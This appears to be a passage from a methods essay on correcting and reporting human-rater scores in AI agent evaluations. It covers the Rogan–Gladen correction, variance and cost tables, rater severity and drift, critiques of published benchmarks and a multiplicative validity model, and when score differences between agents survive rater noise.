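Most evaluators would report 41%, with a 95% interval of 34% to 48%. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using the other two rates as the chances that raters accept good and bad work, gives

(41 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 48%

The corrected score is less precise, because the evaluator has had to estimate three rates instead of one.

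| Source of uncertainty | Variance before dividing by 0.75² | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's 200 deliverables | 0.41 × 0.59 / 200 = 0.00121 | 56% |
| 60 professional deliverables | 0.48² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 60 = 0.00061 | 29% |
| 40 flawed deliverables | 0.52² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 40 = 0.00032 | 15% |

The total gives a standard error of 6.2 points and an interval of about 36% to 60%. This normal approximation is rough because only two of the flawed deliverables were accepted. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* has a version for small samples, which adds a few imaginary acceptances and rejections to each group before calculating. That version gives an interval of 35% to 61%.

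The agent's own tasks contribute most of the variance, but adding more of them isn't the cheapest way to narrow the interval. The next table assumes $5.70 per verdict (11.4 minutes at $30 an hour), $50 per agent run and the Remote Labor Index's average price of about $633 for a professional's project.

| 40 extra deliverables | New margin (from ±12.1) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| From the agent, on new tasks | ±11.5 | $2,200, plus the cost of finding tasks |
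| From professionals, already in hand | ±11.4 | $230 |
| From professionals, newly commissioned | ±11.4 | $25,500 |
| Deliberately flawed | ±11.6 | $230, plus the time to spoil them |

If every task came with a professional's deliverable, as in the Remote Labor Index and GDPval, raters could judge the other 140 for about $800, and the margin would fall to ±10.8. An evaluator without these deliverables would do better to spoil existing work or run more tasks. *How to Correctly Report* recommends a pilot with about ten good and ten bad items to decide how to split the calibration set between the two. Here the best split of 100 items is about 63 to 37, so 60 to 40 is close.

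### Adding the raters

None of these intervals accounts for uncertainty from the choice of raters. If the severity of raters in the wider pool varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points on the agent's work, using four raters adds a standard error of 5 points to the raw score and widens its interval from 34–48% to 29–53%.

The corrected score depends less on how harsh the panel is, because the same people judged all three kinds of work. Suppose a harsher panel accepts only 70% of the professionals' work and 3% of the flawed work. It would accept about 35.2% of the agent's work, and the corrected score would still be (35.2 − 3) / (70 − 3), or 48%. Severity cancels out as long as it affects the agent's good and bad work in the same way as the other deliverables.

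A rater's particular dislike of AI-made work doesn't cancel out. If the standard deviation of this dislike across raters is 5 points, the corrected interval widens to 34–62%. If a separate panel of four had judged the professional and flawed work, the two panels' severities wouldn't cancel out either. Each panel would add its own 5 points to the standard error before the division by 0.75, and the interval would be about 25–71%.

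An evaluator can get such an interval by resampling. A program draws four raters at random from the actual four, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. For each rater drawn, it resamples the deliverables within each of that rater's three groups in the same way. It then calculates the corrected score from all the resampled deliverables. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* resamples tasks and calibration items the same way. With only four raters, resampling understates the spread between them by about 13%, so more raters would make the interval more reliable as well as narrower.

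A complete report also includes rater agreement and drift. Suppose a second rater judges 50 of the agent's deliverables. Both raters accept 15, both reject 25, and each accepts five that the other rejects. Agreement is 80%, both acceptance rates are 40%, and kappa is 0.58. The second rater accepts 15 of the 20 deliverables that the first accepts, which is probably the easiest of these figures to understand.

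To check for drift, the evaluator can compare the first 100 verdicts on the agent's work with the last 100. If raters accepted 43 and then 39, the four-point fall is well within its margin of ±14. This check needs no extra ratings, but it would miss moderate drift, and it can't show a change since last year's evaluation, which requires anchor items.

The 48% also depends on assumptions that no interval covers:

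| Assumption | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| The two calibration rates apply to the agent's work | 48% |
| Raters accept 20% of the agent's bad work, because much of it is nearly good enough | 35% |
| Only 90% of the professionals' work was good | 43% |
| Raters accept only 70% of the agent's good work, because they distrust AI | 55% |

The near misses matter most, so the spoiled deliverables should resemble the agent's actual failures and not just be corrupt files.

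A summary could then read: "Raters accepted 41% of the agent's deliverables (82 of 200), 80% of professionals' (48 of 60) and 5% of deliberately flawed ones (2 of 40). We estimate that 48% of the agent's work was good enough, with a 95% interval of 34–62% that accounts for differences between raters. If raters accepted 20% of the agent's faulty work, the estimate would be 35%."

### What three evaluations disclose

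The ranges in this table are calculations under the stated assumptions. They are not intervals that the evaluators published.

| | Remote Labor Index, 2025 | GDPval, 2025 | METR, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | Best agent passes 2.5% | Best model wins or ties 47.6% | Maintainers' acceptance is 24.2 points below the test score |
| Reported | Exact question; three raters per project; raw agreement; checks of acceptances and some rejections | Experts' backgrounds; blinding and its flaws; nine comparisons per task; agreement and its formula | Maintainers' projects and recruitment; blinding; human baseline; reasons for rejection |
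| Missing | Single raters' acceptance rates; chance-corrected agreement; human baseline | Chance-corrected agreement; comparisons between two human deliverables; corrected score | Agreement between maintainers; uncertainty in the baseline |
| Plausible range | 1% to 8% | 39% to 53% | 12 to 33 points |
| Assumptions | Low end: chance in the choice of projects. High end: raters wrongly rejected 5.8% of what they rejected | Experts err 17.8% of the time on every comparison; no ties; sampling error from 220 tasks | High end: sampling error, including the baseline's. Low end: maintainers would accept 19% of changes that fail the tests |

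Even if the 2.5% score more than tripled, it would still support Mazeika and colleagues' claim that agents failed nearly everything. Correcting the GDPval score lowers it only from 47.6% to about 46%, because errors that are equally common in both directions have little effect near 50%. It is less clear what the score means, because ties count in the model's favour, so readers need to see the share of ties beside the total.

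Checks on a score can also be one-sided. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every acceptance but only 50 rejections. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts re-rate only the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, and about 23% of the new ratings favoured the model. GPT-5 had originally won 39.0% of its comparisons. Ignoring ties, reversing 23% of its losses would raise that to 53%. But a second group of experts would presumably reverse some of its wins too, and if they did so at the same rate, its win rate would be 44%. Evaluators should therefore recheck random samples of both acceptances and rejections.

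METR calculated its standard error by resampling code changes while holding the projects and maintainers fixed. The gap was 18.3 points in scikit-learn, 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest. If these three projects were a random sample of open-source projects, the 95% interval for the average gap would run from about −4 to 61 points. The gap is well established for the projects METR studied, but three projects are too few to show how large it would be elsewhere.

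### Do errors multiply?

Caban, a researcher at the software company Red Hat, argued in August 2026 that an agent evaluation can lose validity at three stages. The tasks may not represent the ability in question, simulated users may not behave like real ones, and judges may be unreliable. Caban gives each stage a value from 0 to 1 and proposes that

overall validity ≤ task validity × simulation validity × judgment validity

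An evaluation that loses 30%, 20% and 25% at the three stages would keep at most 42% (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). If this product is 0.50 or less, Caban would not base consequential deployment decisions on it without independent validation. Caban would redesign the evaluation if the product is 0.30 or less.

The paper also proposes eight standards, which come down to the following:

- Run at least 50 tasks with both simulated and real users, and require an intraclass correlation of at least 0.70 between the results.
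- Have experts check a sample of 100 tasks if a language model wrote them.
- Choose the agreement statistic to fit the design. Cohen's kappa suits only two fixed raters who both judge everything. For ordered scales, report both Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha.
- Require an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety, bias or risk, and 0.80 for decisions on deployment or regulatory compliance.
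- Use automated judges from at least two developers.
- Check simulated users and judges separately for different dialects and demographic groups.
- Always report the agreement statistic, the threshold and the reason for choosing them.

Caban calls the multiplication a conceptual model, not a theorem, and it doesn't follow from the premises. It would be correct if the three values were shares of tasks without a fault and the faults occurred independently, in which case 42% of tasks would have no fault at any stage. But if the faults tended to fall on the same tasks, up to 70% could be fault-free, and if they never overlapped, only 25% would be. The product is therefore not an upper limit unless the faults are independent. Caban maintains that it remains one even when one company's models write the tasks, play the users and judge the results, although that is when faults are likely to coincide.

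The three values also aren't shares of this kind. Judgment validity, for example, is agreement between raters. If raters' errors are independent and their scores have a reliability of 0.49, each rater's scores correlate with the true quality at √0.49, or 0.70. This correlation is the usual measure of validity, but Caban's formula would cap validity at 0.49 even with perfect tasks and no simulated users.

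Errors in a pass rate can also cancel out. A broken task may fail an agent that did the work properly, while a lenient judge passes one that didn't. Caban sets OSWorld's task validity at 0.72 because faulty scoring had underestimated performance on one group of its tasks by 28%. An evaluator who knows that a score is too low can adjust it upwards, so treating the 28% as lost information is misleading. It is more useful to report the problems at each stage separately, and say whether they raise or lower the score, than to multiply them together.

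Caban doesn't apply the full formula to any real benchmark. Three of the four benchmarks he examined use fixed rules to score the work, so there is no agreement between raters to measure, and nobody has published the relevant figure for the fourth.

Caban chose the 55 evaluation papers in his survey to illustrate different failures, so its figures don't show how common misused or missing agreement statistics are in the field. He found that 26 of the papers reported no chance-corrected agreement, and he and three language models agreed well on which statistic each paper used (alpha 0.83). But five of the 26 contained no ratings, which leaves 21 of 50. Others, including the papers on OSWorld and SWE-bench, score work by fixed rules, for which Caban himself considers agreement undefined. He also found that 80% of the papers misuse or omit agreement statistics, but the codings behind that figure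 had an alpha of about 0.55, below his own minimum. He discloses this and gives a range of 61% to 84%.

The agreement thresholds can show when to investigate, but they shouldn't be used as pass marks. Alpha, like kappa, falls when all the work is of similar quality, so equally careful raters could clear 0.80 on one agent's work and miss it on another's. Caban cites a study in which three psychiatrists judging chatbots' replies on mental health had an alpha of −0.20, and concludes that the researchers' definition of the quality being rated wasn't precise enough. That is plausible, but the acceptance rates or the spread of scores would help rule out the possibility that the replies were of similar quality.

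### What the extra work costs

Several of the eight items cost almost nothing, because the evaluator already has the question, the votes and the raters' acceptance rates. In the worked report, the professional and flawed deliverables and the second ratings add 150 verdicts to the original 200. At 11.4 minutes each, the added verdicts take 28.5 hours and cost $855 at the assumed wage, compared with $10,000 to run the agent on 200 tasks at $50 each. At GDPval's $86 per review, 150 verdicts would cost about $13,000, still much less than the roughly $170,000 needed to grade one model on GDPval.

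Cost is a stronger objection when the evaluator would have to commission human work because none exists. An evaluator who can't afford that can still measure reviewers' leniency with deliberately spoiled work and publish a range for the human baseline.

### When a correction misleads

A corrected score can look more reliable than it is, particularly when an evaluator measures raters' error rates on one agent's work and uses them to correct another agent's score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested this with automated judges. The paper summarises a judge by *J*, the rate at which the judge passes right answers minus the rate at which it passes wrong ones. In the worked report, *J* for the human raters is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75.

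In one simulation, the second model was truly 5 points better than the first, and *J* was 0.3 for the first model's answers. When *J* was 0.6 for the second model's answers, correcting both scores with shared error rates gave a worse estimate of the difference than leaving them uncorrected. The same problem appeared in real data, where two automated judges marked two models' answers to biology questions. *J* was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other with the first judge, and 0.18 and 0.53 with the second. Comparing the models with shared error rates put the worse one ahead with high confidence.

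The paper recommends reporting *J* for each model, with an interval, before relying on any correction. For human raters, this means inspecting a sample of each agent's work more slowly to establish its true quality. An evaluator who can't do that can still publish the raw score, the calibration rates and a table of alternative assumptions, so that readers who reject the correction can ignore it. Publishing only the raw score still involves an assumption, because 41% is the share of good work only if raters' errors cancel out.

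### Which comparisons survive the noise

Some differences are so large that rater error hardly matters. On the Remote Labor Index, Manus scored 2.5% in 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026. On the normal scale, leniency alone could explain that rise only if the raters' standard had fallen by 1.74 standard deviations. The typical spread in severity between individual raters, 10 percentage points near a 50% pass rate, is about 0.25 standard deviations, so the later panel would have to be more lenient than the earlier one by about seven times that spread.

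If Fable 5.2 actually did only 2.5% of projects well, and raters accepted 90% of those, false acceptances could explain the rise only if raters also accepted about 40% of its bad work. That might happen if nearly all of its failures were near misses, but such work would still be far better than the corrupt and incomplete files of 2025, so we can safely conclude that agents improved greatly. The scores don't establish that Fable 5.2 meets the standard 16 times as often as Manus, because that ratio depends on how raters treat near misses.

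The case is different for two agents that score 41% and 44%. The table's assumptions are 200 tasks per agent, four raters per panel, a severity spread of 10 points, and a true difference of 3 points. When both agents do the same tasks, the verdicts on the two agents are also assumed to differ for a quarter of the tasks.

| Comparison | Margin on the difference | Chance that the worse agent scores higher |
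|---|---|---|
| Same tasks, same raters | ±6.9 points | 20% |
| Different tasks, same raters | ±9.7 points | 27% |
| Different tasks, different raters | ±16.9 points | 36% |

If the same raters judged both agents on the same tasks, the evaluator would need about 1,060 tasks to reduce the margin to ±3 points. If a different panel of four judged each agent, the margin would stay near ±14 points however many tasks the evaluator added. Correcting both scores with the same error rates wouldn't help, because it would increase the difference and the margin by the same factor.

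A 3-point difference between two agents' scores could come from rater error, even if the difference is measured precisely. If both agents did 48% of their tasks well, but raters accepted 5% of one agent's bad work and 11% of the other's, their scores would differ by about 3 points. Ranking agents this close therefore requires separate rater error rates for each agent.
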